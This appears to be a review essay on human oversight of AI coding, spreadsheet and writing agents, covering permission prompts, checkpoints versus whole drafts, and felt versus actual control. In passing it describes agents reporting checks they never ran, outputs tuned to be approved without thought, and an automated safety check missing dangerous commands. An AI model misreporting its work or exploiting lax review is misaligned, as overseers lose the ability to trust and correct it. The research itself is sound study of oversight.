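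These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Developers who work on sensitive systems may prefer manual approval, and their mistakes would be more serious even if they reviewed carefully. The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so we can't rule this out. The grading model may also have made mistakes. The result is consistent with poor human review but adds little to the experiment's evidence.

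Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more code contributions. Its commercial interest is a reason for other groups to repeat the work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI tools, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is a better solution than constant requests for approval. But he points out that the automated check would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do damage.

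How much the remaining 11% matters depends on what the automated check replaces. The testers let 86% of dangerous actions through, so an agent in auto mode could attempt nearly eight times as many before more got past the check than got past the testers. But the check might be worse than a person who reads every command. Anthropic concedes in its earlier post that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

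### A checkpoint can protect a bad system

Rubber-stamping that misses errors wastes people's time, and Green argues that it can also do harm. He examined 41 policy documents about human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can comply by adding a nominal human sign-off. Others require officials to keep their discretion, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

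Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that policies requiring human oversight depend on. The policies still reassure legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to be checking gets blamed. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said facial recognition had not failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the officers should have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose the system.

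He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they begin. He does not conclude that governments should remove the humans.

The claim that people are incapable of oversight is weaker for coding agents, because a developer who reads a command can often see that it will delete a folder, whereas a judge may never learn whether the defendant she detained would have reoffended. A developer can also usually turn the prompts off, and she often bears the consequences herself. But the point about blame applies directly. If an agent deletes a customer's files after the developer clicked "allow", the vendor can say that a human approved it, even if the prompt gave her no practical way to understand what the command would do.

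### Reviewers may get worse with practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to step in when it fails. A developer who spends a year approving an agent's code may write little of her own and gradually lose her sense of what looks wrong. A day away from the prompts may restore some of her attention, as it did for the students in the app store, but it won't restore a skill she no longer uses.

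They also describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. AI developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system worked well, but a tired reviewer may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If developers then train the system on such approvals, it will produce more summaries that are easy to approve without thought, and reviewers will examine them even less.

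This position paper contains no new experiment. Its evidence for declining skill comes from research on older forms of automation, early studies of people using AI, and programmers' accounts of their own work. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that any existing system has gone through it.

They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn to supervise agents well. Still, practice alone seems unlikely to be enough. The students in the app store had three weeks to adapt, and over that time they came to refuse fewer of the apps they knew they should refuse.

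Mitchell and colleagues think better design and working practices could slow the decline. They suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, planting known errors to see whether anyone notices, and having people regularly do the work without AI so they can still recognise when the AI is wrong.

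## The case for judging whole drafts

If people stop reading checkpoints, one answer is to have fewer of them. The system writes a complete draft, and the person accepts, revises or discards it. Defenders of this approach want people to focus their judgement on the final result, which they can't see at a checkpoint halfway through.

### Some qualities belong to the whole

Suppose Nora wants the last chorus of Daniel's song to feel like a release. That depends on how restrained the verses and bridge are, so she can't judge it from the chorus alone. Similarly, every paragraph of an essay may be sound even though the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

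Eight sections make 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and any pair may fit together well or badly. If Nora picks the sections in order, she commits to the earlier section of each pair before she can hear the two together. She can go back and change it later, but then she is revising a draft.

For songs and essays, this argument rests more on examples like these than on experiments, but there is better evidence for programs. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had coding agents build the same application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team posts comments about how a project went, and a human grader checked each build against 14 criteria. Of the 100 first-try failures, 55 concerned installing or deploying the application. Someone who approved each screen as the agent built it would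 probably have missed those. But a developer can also deploy a bare skeleton on the first day and redeploy after each step, so the result supports testing the assembled program early as much as waiting for the end.

### A draft can do the work of a question

In Kim, Lee and colleagues' model, people discover what they want when a response brings it up. A question about tone brings up only tone, but a finished song also brings up details such as length, the singer's voice and the rhyme in line six, some of which nobody would have thought to ask about.

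Some software teams now build a feature first and then judge it. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic recalled product managers who took six months to agree on a specification before anyone wrote code. She said going from an idea to a working feature now takes perhaps a week. At that speed, building a feature is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone wants it. Her team releases features to Anthropic's own staff first and ships the ones that staff keep using.

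The difficulty with judging whole drafts is that a polished one can anchor people and keep them from imagining anything else. One remedy is to look at several drafts before reacting to any of them.

### Several drafts before the first verdict

In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010), Dow, Glassco and colleagues asked 33 people who were not professional designers to make a banner ad for a student-run magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and a final ad, with the same time for each, and received a short written critique of every prototype. The serial group got each critique before starting the next prototype. The parallel group made three prototypes before getting critiques of them, then made two more, got critiques of those, and made the final ad.

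| | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings of the final ad | 445 | 398 |
| Expert rating of the final ad (out of 50) | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity of each person's ads (higher means more alike) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Change in confidence (20-point scale) | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| People who took the critiques as negative | 0 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

One person in the serial group admitted they "pretty much stuck with the same idea". The researchers think early feedback leads people to polish their first design, while seeing several designs side by side lets them compare.

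The gains were modest. The parallel group's final ads drew 296 clicks and the other group's drew 205. A simple test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the gap. The researchers' analysis, which compared individual ads and allowed for creativity scores, found a difference that was just significant. The experts, who didn't know which group had made which ad, also preferred the parallel ads. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, a later study, also found more success and wider exploration with parallel prototypes, though its participants seemed largely unaware of the benefit.

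Both groups in the advertising experiment judged complete ads, so it did not compare whole drafts with steps. Its result counts against both generating one song and then fixing it and building one song section by section. The participants also made their prototypes by hand and may have learned from making them. Nora learns little from pressing a button three times, especially if the three songs are nearly the same. The parallel group also still revised its work after criticism. In an earlier experiment, *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer found that people who could iterate under time pressure did better than people who couldn't.

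### When the first attempt is usually right

Stopping takes time and attention. Wu said users really dislike it when Claude Code says it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, surveyed 21 experienced users and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

Better models make those stops harder to justify. Suppose a job has 20 steps, checking one step takes a minute, and checking a finished draft takes 10 minutes. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake in any step, independent of the others, and assume for now that the person spots every mistake either way. She redoes a faulty step, or regenerates a faulty draft, until it is right. Her expected checking time in minutes is:

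step by step: 20 ÷ (1 − *e*)

whole drafts: 10 ÷ (1 − *e*)²⁰

If 10% of steps go wrong, working step by step takes her 22 minutes and whole drafts take 82. If 1% go wrong, step by step takes 20 minutes and whole drafts take 12. The two methods break even at an error rate of about 3.6%. Below that, she still spends time on every checkpoint, though most of them turn up no errors.

Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 51% of 20-request chains. With these invented checking times, whole drafts would take her about 20 minutes, so those agents are close to the break-even point. On shorter jobs, or with better agents, whole drafts would be faster.

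First-try reliability rose sharply in Mehta's runs when the model was set to reason more. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since surpassed, met every criterion on the first try in 5 of 18 runs at the lower setting and 16 of 18 at the higher one. The number of corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3, and the median cost rose by 9 to 29%. Giving the agent a tool for inspecting its own running interface raised the cost by 42 to 68% without improving the results, largely because most of the faults were in places the tool couldn't inspect. The runs covered one application and relied on one grader, and Mehta did not assign the conditions at random.

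Wu's account fits this. In early 2025 she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often denied the request. With Claude Fable, she said, "you can actually one-shot a ton of features". She works for the company that sells the model, and she gave no success rate.

### A specification is not a wish

Mehta's agents had a document listing the features to build, and the grader checked the result against the requirements that existed at the start (*I*₀ in Kim, Lee and colleagues' notation). But a person judges a draft against whatever she wants when she sees it.

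Among the same runs, all 45 Claude Code runs without any instruction about design scored exactly 3 out of 5 for appearance, while runs with one averaged about 4.5 or more. The models could make an attractive interface but did so only when asked. A user who hadn't realised that she cared about appearance would have received a perfect first attempt and then wanted changes. Asking for polish also made the first attempt less reliable. At the higher reasoning setting, all six runs with the plain specification were perfect, but only one of six was perfect when Mehta added a paragraph requesting a premium look.

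Professional standards also cover more than whether code works. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers judged 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected many that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. But they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so some of those rejections reflect inconsistent judgement. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that compares coding agents with senior engineers, 203 of the 374 must-pass criteria (54%) do not concern whether the code works. Many of these cover things like whether the agent verified its work and reported it truthfully.

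Even when a system is highly reliable on the first try, people may therefore still ask for changes, but more likely because of something they have just discovered than because the system got something wrong.

### Faults buried in a large output

The break-even calculation assumed that people notice every mistake in a finished draft. That is more plausible for Nora, who can listen to a whole song in three minutes, than for a developer who receives 2,000 lines of code and may not read them all. Opponents of one-shot generation expect the developer to miss important mistakes.

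Most evidence on this concerns *pull requests*, sets of proposed changes that colleagues usually review before the code joins a project. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 47% said they encountered overly large changes at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. 60% said they encountered overly large changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

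*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether AI-written changes are larger. At one firm, described in *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, the median change was 66 lines in a project with light AI use and 210 in a similar project where agents wrote everything. The post doesn't count missed bugs, but it cites an older study by SmartBear and Cisco in which reviewers found fewer defects per line once a change passed about 200 lines. Reviewers may have missed more defects in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine code.

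Reviewers don't look at everything either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. But in projects with both agent-written and human-written requests, 29% of the agents' requests and 35% of the humans' went unreviewed. By a calculation from their counts, at least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the humans'. People's comments differed more, with instructions to an AI tool making up 26% of human comments on the agents' requests and 2% on the humans'.

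The direct test would be to plant bugs in large AI-written changes and count how many people miss, but none of these studies did that. Later problems with the code are a rougher guide, and the findings conflict. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, reports data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. Developers shipping more code could alone explain the rise in bugs per developer, but not the rise in incidents per pull request. By contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human-written ones. However, people revert only the faults they notice, and they may give agents easier work.

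### Tests, summaries and starting again

Defenders of whole drafts reply that nobody has to read 2,000 lines unaided. Automated tests can check a finished program in minutes, but only for what somebody thought to test. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns of code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong", for example because a permission check is missing from a branch that no test reaches. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 examples by changing documented behaviour in software without making any existing test fail. The eight AI models they asked to find the changes missed many of them. Because the researchers made these faults deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how common such faults are.

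But AI reviewers are improving fast. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 open-source changes, each containing a bug that people had eventually found. The best reviewer caught 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It did worse on a company's private code and on large changes, where human reviewers most need help.

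A summary can direct a reader to the risky parts. The tool in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) ranks the regions of a large change by how much they need human scrutiny. A summary by the agent that wrote the code is less dependable, because the agent may omit a decision it didn't identify as a decision, or report a check it never ran. However, Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the most to review adopted it first.

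Finally, a bad draft now takes little effort to replace. Shihipar told Willison that rewriting a program from scratch, long considered a classic mistake, is now a good idea if there is a thorough set of tests. But each new draft needs its own review. In seven of Mehta's runs with identical instructions and settings on an older model, the interface's styling code ranged from 41 to 626 lines, so a reviewer who had read one version would have known little about the next.

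A person can also review a finished output in pieces. GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request when a change touches more than five unrelated files or when they can't state its purpose in one sentence. The Claude Code team divides its reviews by risk. A person still reviews every change to the product's core, but an AI reviewer now handles changes to the outer layers on its own. Before that, the team spent more than six months adding faults the AI reviewer had missed to its tests.

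## Do people who feel in control have more control? Evidence from spreadsheet agents

In studies of spreadsheet agents, people consistently felt more in control when the agent invited them to intervene, but their finished work was about the same. The comparison is fairly direct because researchers had the same people do similar jobs with an agent that invites intervention and with one that doesn't. Defenders of small steps expect people who take part in the work to get better results, while critics of checkpoints expect them to feel involved but still miss the errors.

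### PISTA against an ordinary agent

PISTA runs in a panel beside an Excel workbook. Before it changes anything, it lists the actions it plans to take and the decisions the user may have a view on, such as how to treat missing values. At each pause, it explains what it has just done and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask about the step, correct it or move on, and can switch between the branches that some corrections create.

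Sabouri and colleagues recruited 16 people, 12 of them graduate students, for their experiment, published in April 2026. Each participant did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version without these features, which edited the workbook directly and then summarised its changes. Each task had five requirements, such as a working price lookup or the removal of duplicates.

| Average | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
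|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts per session | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points in the person's explanation of the work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The success rates differ by only about two requirements out of 80. Participants still rated their control over PISTA higher, and 12 of the 16 said it made them feel more ownership of the result.

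The count of detected issues is weak evidence that PISTA's users caught more errors. Sabouri and colleagues report 34 issues across all sessions with PISTA and 28 with the other agent, but they give no significance test for the difference, and they count issues that the software detected as well as those that people did. Nobody planted the errors, so the two agents may have made different numbers of mistakes, and a person who finds both of two errors has done better than one who finds three out of six.

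Participants did describe errors they thought they would otherwise have missed. Five of them credited the list of decisions that PISTA shows before it starts, but such a list might work just as well with a one-shot agent. Only six of the 16 used the formula display, although the argument that users can catch a bad formula before it fills 500 cells depends on their looking at that display.

The paper gives two different prompt counts for PISTA and doesn't explain why they differ. The lower count may leave out local edits. The counts differ by about one prompt per session, which would fit the researchers' remark that people replaced repeated prompting with "a single, targeted edit". The reported statistical test uses the lower count. If the higher count is the true total, the reduction was less than one prompt per session, though the prompts were still much shorter.

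One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Sabouri and colleagues emphasise the opposite pattern, in which people checked carefully and came to trust the agent because of what they saw. They call this calibrated trust, but trust is calibrated only if it matches how often the agent is right. People met about half the requirements with either agent, so trusting PISTA more made their trust less accurate, unless they had trusted the ordinary agent too little.

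### Tasks with known errors

An earlier experiment offers a better test of error catching, because the researchers knew what was wrong with every task. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) gave 18 experienced Python users three data analysis tools. The conversational tool solved the whole task and then took follow-up requests. The "Stepwise" tool solved one step at a time and let the user edit its assumptions and code. The "Phasewise" tool presented its assumptions about the whole task, then a plan, then the code, and let the user edit all three.

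Each task contained two traps. For example, when someone asked for the top-rated Nivea products, the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and misread the ratings column. The researchers ran every task ten times on each tool to confirm that the AI always failed without help. They also told participants that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes.

Participants felt more in control with both editable tools than with the conversational tool, and said it was easier to step in and verify the work. Yet in 31 of the 108 tasks, they said they had finished while an error remained. This happened in 13 of 36 tasks with the conversational tool, 10 of 36 with Phasewise and 8 of 36 with Stepwise. The differences were not statistically significant.

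The researchers also found no difference in success, but their procedure made a difference unlikely. When a participant missed an error, the experimenter pointed it out and let them continue, so people eventually completed 101 of the 108 tasks. Four of the seven failures occurred with Stepwise. Completion times were similar, at roughly 9 minutes with the conversational tool, 10 with Stepwise and 11 with Phasewise.

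When using Stepwise, one participant felt less need to validate the result because they had inspected each step, much like the PISTA user who became less thorough. Kazemitabaar and colleagues interpret the ratings cautiously, writing that "actual control should be measured in future work".

### A plan that few people edited

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested plan approval instead of pauses during the work. They built a Plan Mode for an Excel agent and compared it with Act Mode, in which the same agent starts work immediately. In Plan Mode, the agent asks clarifying questions in the chat and then writes a plan of at most seven short steps in a separate pane. The user can reword, reorder, add or delete steps there, request changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps and look at the result.

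In February 2026, 24 people who already knew Excel formulas did one open-ended task in each mode. Some made a personal budget and a schedule, while others used large datasets to plan a holiday and choose a film.

| Average per task | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct requirements expressed | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Share of requirements voiced only after the agent had made edits | 14% | 41% |
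| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions. They asked for about as many different things in both modes, but sooner in Plan Mode, so the questions seem to have led them to state requirements earlier without adding many new ones. Kumar and colleagues suspect that users would have mentioned most of these requirements later, or that the agent would have met them without being told.

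The two modes produced similar workbooks. The median budget had 9 features in Plan Mode and 10.5 in Act Mode, and people choosing a holiday or film used a median of 4.5 and 5 columns of data. Twenty-two people were very satisfied with the spreadsheet from Plan Mode and 23 with the one from Act Mode. But when comparing the tools, they preferred Plan Mode for communicating what they wanted and steering the agent towards it.

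Counting features is a crude way to detect better steering. A budget with a category for debt payments and one without it both have "expenses by category", though only one may suit its user. Since people were making spreadsheets for themselves, a good measure would compare each workbook with what its owner wanted. The satisfaction question was an attempt at this, but the only answers were "very satisfied" and "very unsatisfied", and hardly anyone chose the second.

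Some people disliked planning. Those who refined their spreadsheets in both modes were more neutral about the tools. People doing the data analysis were less keen on Plan Mode than those making something from scratch were. One person said that in Act Mode, "You can just change your mind on the fly."

### Is a control worth having if nobody uses it?

Only two of the 24 participants edited the plan in its pane, and six ran part of it before deciding whether to continue. Yet 14 praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and argue that these features have value even when people don't use them. They accept that the features may not improve the result, but think they may still improve the collaboration.

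A person can control a result without editing it. Suppose Nora asks the agent for a budget for Daniel's party, and one step of the plan divides the cost equally among the guests. She wanted that, so she changes nothing. If she had wanted only the family to pay, she would have rewritten the step. She therefore controlled how the budget divides the cost, even though a log of her clicks would show no edits.

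But this works only if she reads the plan and would notice a step she didn't want. If she would have pressed "Execute" whatever was in the plan, the edit button gave her no control, and the log would look the same. Sabouri and colleagues cite research in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people. Researchers could find out which kind of user the 22 non-editors were by adding to some plans a step that contradicts the person's request.

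The preference for Plan Mode may also have little to do with the unused buttons. People did act in Plan Mode, mostly by answering questions. Ten of the 24 changed the first plan in the chat or the pane, and Claude Code's users rejected a similar share of plans (39%). Before the task, a researcher had also shown participants how to edit and partially run a plan, while the Act Mode tutorial had no comparable features to demonstrate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected people's opinions. An experiment that kept the clarifying questions but locked the plan would show how much the editing features add.

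### Sliders that do nothing

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) more directly tested unused controls, along with controls that don't work, by studying social media settings whose effects are hard to verify. In interviews and an online study, people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, "whether they worked or not". When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random.

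A larger follow-up, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with either a slider that filtered posts by popularity, an identical-looking slider that shuffled them, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no slider. The original placebo had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In the follow-up, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

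The earlier placebo may have been useful by accident. In the original experiment, people saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let them see more posts, even if those posts were random. Hsu and colleagues let everyone scroll as far as they liked.

Even so, people who used the fake slider felt slightly more in control. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of a high control rating from 8% to 12%. The estimated effect was at least as large as the working slider's, though both estimates are uncertain. In this setting, how much control people felt seems to have depended very little on whether the slider worked.

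In the main experiment, people who had a slider but didn't use it felt no more in control than people without one. In follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, they did feel more in control, but were no more satisfied with the feed. This gives some support to Kumar and colleagues' idea as a claim about feeling in control, but not as a claim that people like the outcome more.

A spreadsheet differs from a feed because the user can usually see what her action did. If she tells PISTA to use three decimal places, they appear. A control is more likely to be a placebo when it is further removed from the result. Kazemitabaar and colleagues noticed that after people changed an assumption, the code the language model wrote sometimes didn't seem to reflect the change. In those cases, a person who didn't read the code would have felt in control of a setting that had no effect.

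*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) also provides evidence against the idea that choice alone gives people a false sense of control. In its 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, letting people choose between functionally identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made them think they were more likely to get what they wanted. When it did, it was because some of them already believed the options differed.

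The Plan Mode results fit this fairly well. People said they could steer the agent better in Plan Mode, but did not say that it gave them a better spreadsheet. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" may mean either "I could have changed things" or "I did change things". If PISTA's users meant that they could have changed things, they were right, because PISTA gave them more ways to intervene. But their feeling of control is not evidence that the results were closer to what they wanted.

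### The same agent behind two interfaces

A recent experiment comes close to testing felt and actual control together, though its agent works across several applications instead of in a spreadsheet. Yang, Pu and colleagues (*Task-State Governance*, 2026) showed 37 people recorded runs of an agent through two interfaces. One was a chat beside a view of the agent's screen. The other, TaskVM, listed what the agent should change, what it must leave alone and what the applications currently showed, and had buttons for pausing and rolling back. The agent took the same scripted actions and made the same scripted mistakes in both, so any difference in felt control had to come from the interface.

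People rated their control over correcting and redirecting the agent at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat. More people also rolled back the agent's work with TaskVM (11 people, 17 times in total) than with the chat (2 people, 4 times in total). Yet when the researchers scored whether people had made the right correction at a set point, the pass rate was 12 out of 35 with each interface.

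That would show that felt control can rise while actual control stays the same, but the detailed results are odd. By the end of the trial, 18 people had passed only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither, and nobody with both. If each person had an even chance of passing each time, and the two results were independent, the probability of at most one of the 37 people getting the same result with both interfaces would be below one in a billion. Something else probably decided who passed, perhaps the order of the interfaces or the tasks each person received. Yang and colleagues treat the equal pass rates as a check on the experimental set-up, not as proof that the interfaces work equally well.

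### How large an improvement could the studies have missed?

Perhaps people did get better results from the stepwise tools, and the experiments were too small to show it. In the PISTA experiment, success rates varied enormously between sessions, with standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.40. Assuming that a person's scores with the two agents were unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.31² + 0.40²) ÷ √16 ≈ 0.127

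and the 95% confidence interval is

0.03 ± 2.13 × 0.127, or about −0.24 to +0.30.

The data are therefore compatible with PISTA helping people meet one and a half more of the five requirements, or with it causing them to meet over one fewer. "Comparable success rates" accurately describes the averages, but similar averages don't establish that the agents were equally good.

The same problem affects the results for known errors in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tasks. People overlooked an error in 36% of tasks with the conversational tool and 22% with Stepwise. A real difference of that size would matter to anyone who relies on such analyses, but a study would need roughly 170 independent tasks with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and this one had 36. The difference is still the most promising hint in these experiments that smaller steps help people catch errors, and a larger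 study would be well worth running.

The tasks were also short. Participants usually had about 15 minutes, which may be too little time for an early mistake to do much damage. In the Plan Mode study, people liked planning more for the two longer tasks. Kumar and colleagues report only descriptive statistics, and each median for the budgets and schedules comes from only a few workbooks.

Small samples can't explain everything, though, because the same few people were enough to reveal differences in felt control in all three spreadsheet and data-analysis studies. If the tools also improved the results, the improvement was probably smaller, relative to how much people varied, than the change in felt control. Google has also surpassed Gemini 3.0 Flash, the model PISTA ran on, and a more reliable agent would leave fewer errors for people to catch, with or without pauses.

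### Understanding and effort

The benefit may lie in how well people understand the agent's work rather than in the finished spreadsheet. After each task in the PISTA study, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted how often they mentioned a step, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a specific cell or value. People who had used PISTA mentioned these about one and a half times as often as people who had used the ordinary agent, who talked mainly about where it had gone wrong.

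This was a statistically significant difference in something people did, so it is better evidence than a rating. But PISTA had displayed explanations and formulas all along, so some participants may have repeated what they had read. Asking them to predict what happens when a price changes, or to find a fault in a formula, would be a stronger test. Yang and colleagues asked roughly this sort of question about the state of the applications. People were about 70% confident with both interfaces, but answered everything correctly in 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat. This difference of three cases is weak evidence in the same direction.

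The evidence for saved effort is more mixed. PISTA's users typed less because they could point to the step they wanted to change instead of describing the whole task again. With Plan Mode, people spent fewer turns on refinements but took 18% longer overall. The agent did less work, generating about 11,000 tokens per task instead of 17,000. Planning moved some of the person's work to the beginning, which could be worthwhile if the early decisions are easier to make.

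Better understanding could also help after the session ends. If Nora's party budget stops adding up when she inserts a column for children, she will find it easier to fix if she knows which formula counts the guests. Researchers could test this by bringing people back after a week, breaking their spreadsheets and asking them to make repairs without the agent. In the Plan Mode study, Kumar and colleagues offered to send participants their finished budgets and schedules, and could have learned more by sending a short message a month later to ask who was still using them.

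## Writing: does the size of each suggestion change who steers the text?

A writing assistant can suggest anything from a few words to a whole draft. People who accept a little text at a time tend to feel more ownership of the result, much as people felt more in control of stepwise spreadsheet agents. But smaller suggestions don't necessarily keep the text closer to what the writer meant to say. Experiments with biased assistants have found that short suggestions can change what people argue and what they believe afterwards, often without their noticing.

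### Sentences against paragraphs

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) compared two sizes of suggestion in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*. They recruited 131 people through the health system of an American university in 2023. Each person wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words, one without suggestions, one with next-sentence suggestions and one with next-paragraph suggestions. Pressing Tab displayed up to five suggestions from GPT-3, which the writer could accept, edit or dismiss. Two raters scored the essays.

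| Change compared with writing alone | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (7-point scale) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Words per unit of time | no reliable change | nearly a fifth more |
| Ownership (20-point scale) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Satisfaction (20-point scale) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Influence people thought the AI had (20-point scale) | +5.07 | +5.91 |

People who got the smaller suggestions felt more ownership of their essays but wrote worse ones. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that stopping to judge isolated sentences interrupted people's thinking. Paragraph suggestions helped most among people who didn't write regularly, raising their scores by 0.53 points, compared with 0.07 for regular writers. The suggestions had no reliable effect on professionals, but only about seven took part.

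The gain from paragraph suggestions is uncertain. The researchers used only three of the six possible orders, so 78 people tried paragraph suggestions immediately after sentence suggestions and nobody did the reverse. Practice with the tool could therefore explain part of the difference. The standard error for the gain in quality is also suspiciously small, at 0.06 for paragraphs compared with 0.13 for sentences, although the two standard errors are nearly equal for most other outcomes. If 0.06 is a misprint for 0.13, chance could easily explain the gain.

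The ownership and satisfaction questions began with a statement that the person had collaborated with an AI, which makes little sense for an essay written alone. Comparing sentence suggestions with paragraph suggestions is therefore safer than comparing either one with no help. Nobody recorded beforehand what people wanted to argue, so we can't tell from the scores which size of suggestion brought them closer to it.

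*TombWriter* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people refined whole drafts written by a language model. The participants stayed close to the first version and produced more similar results, and experts suffered most. This fits Dhillon and colleagues' finding that large suggestions mainly help people who seldom write.

The timing of a suggestion may matter as much as its size. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) gave students different amounts of access to a model. Most of those with access used it in the last fifth of their writing session. By then they had presumably settled their argument, so even a long suggestion would have had less influence on the essay's direction. Average writing time went up with more access.

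### Short suggestions from a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, also running on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second and a half. They could accept its text one word at a time. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in another that it is bad.

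Independent judges then labelled every sentence. People writing alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The positive assistant doubled the odds of a "good" label, which implies a rise to about 44%, and the critical assistant doubled the odds of a "bad" label, which implies a rise to about 55%.

This is in effect the steering test applied to the assistant instead of the writer. When the researchers changed what the assistant argued for, the result changed, so the assistant steered part of the text. Yet people wrote most of the text themselves, accepting nothing from the assistant in 63% of their sentences and taking only 11.5% of sentences entirely from it. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still substantial among those who spent four to six minutes.

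Their stated opinions moved too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced.

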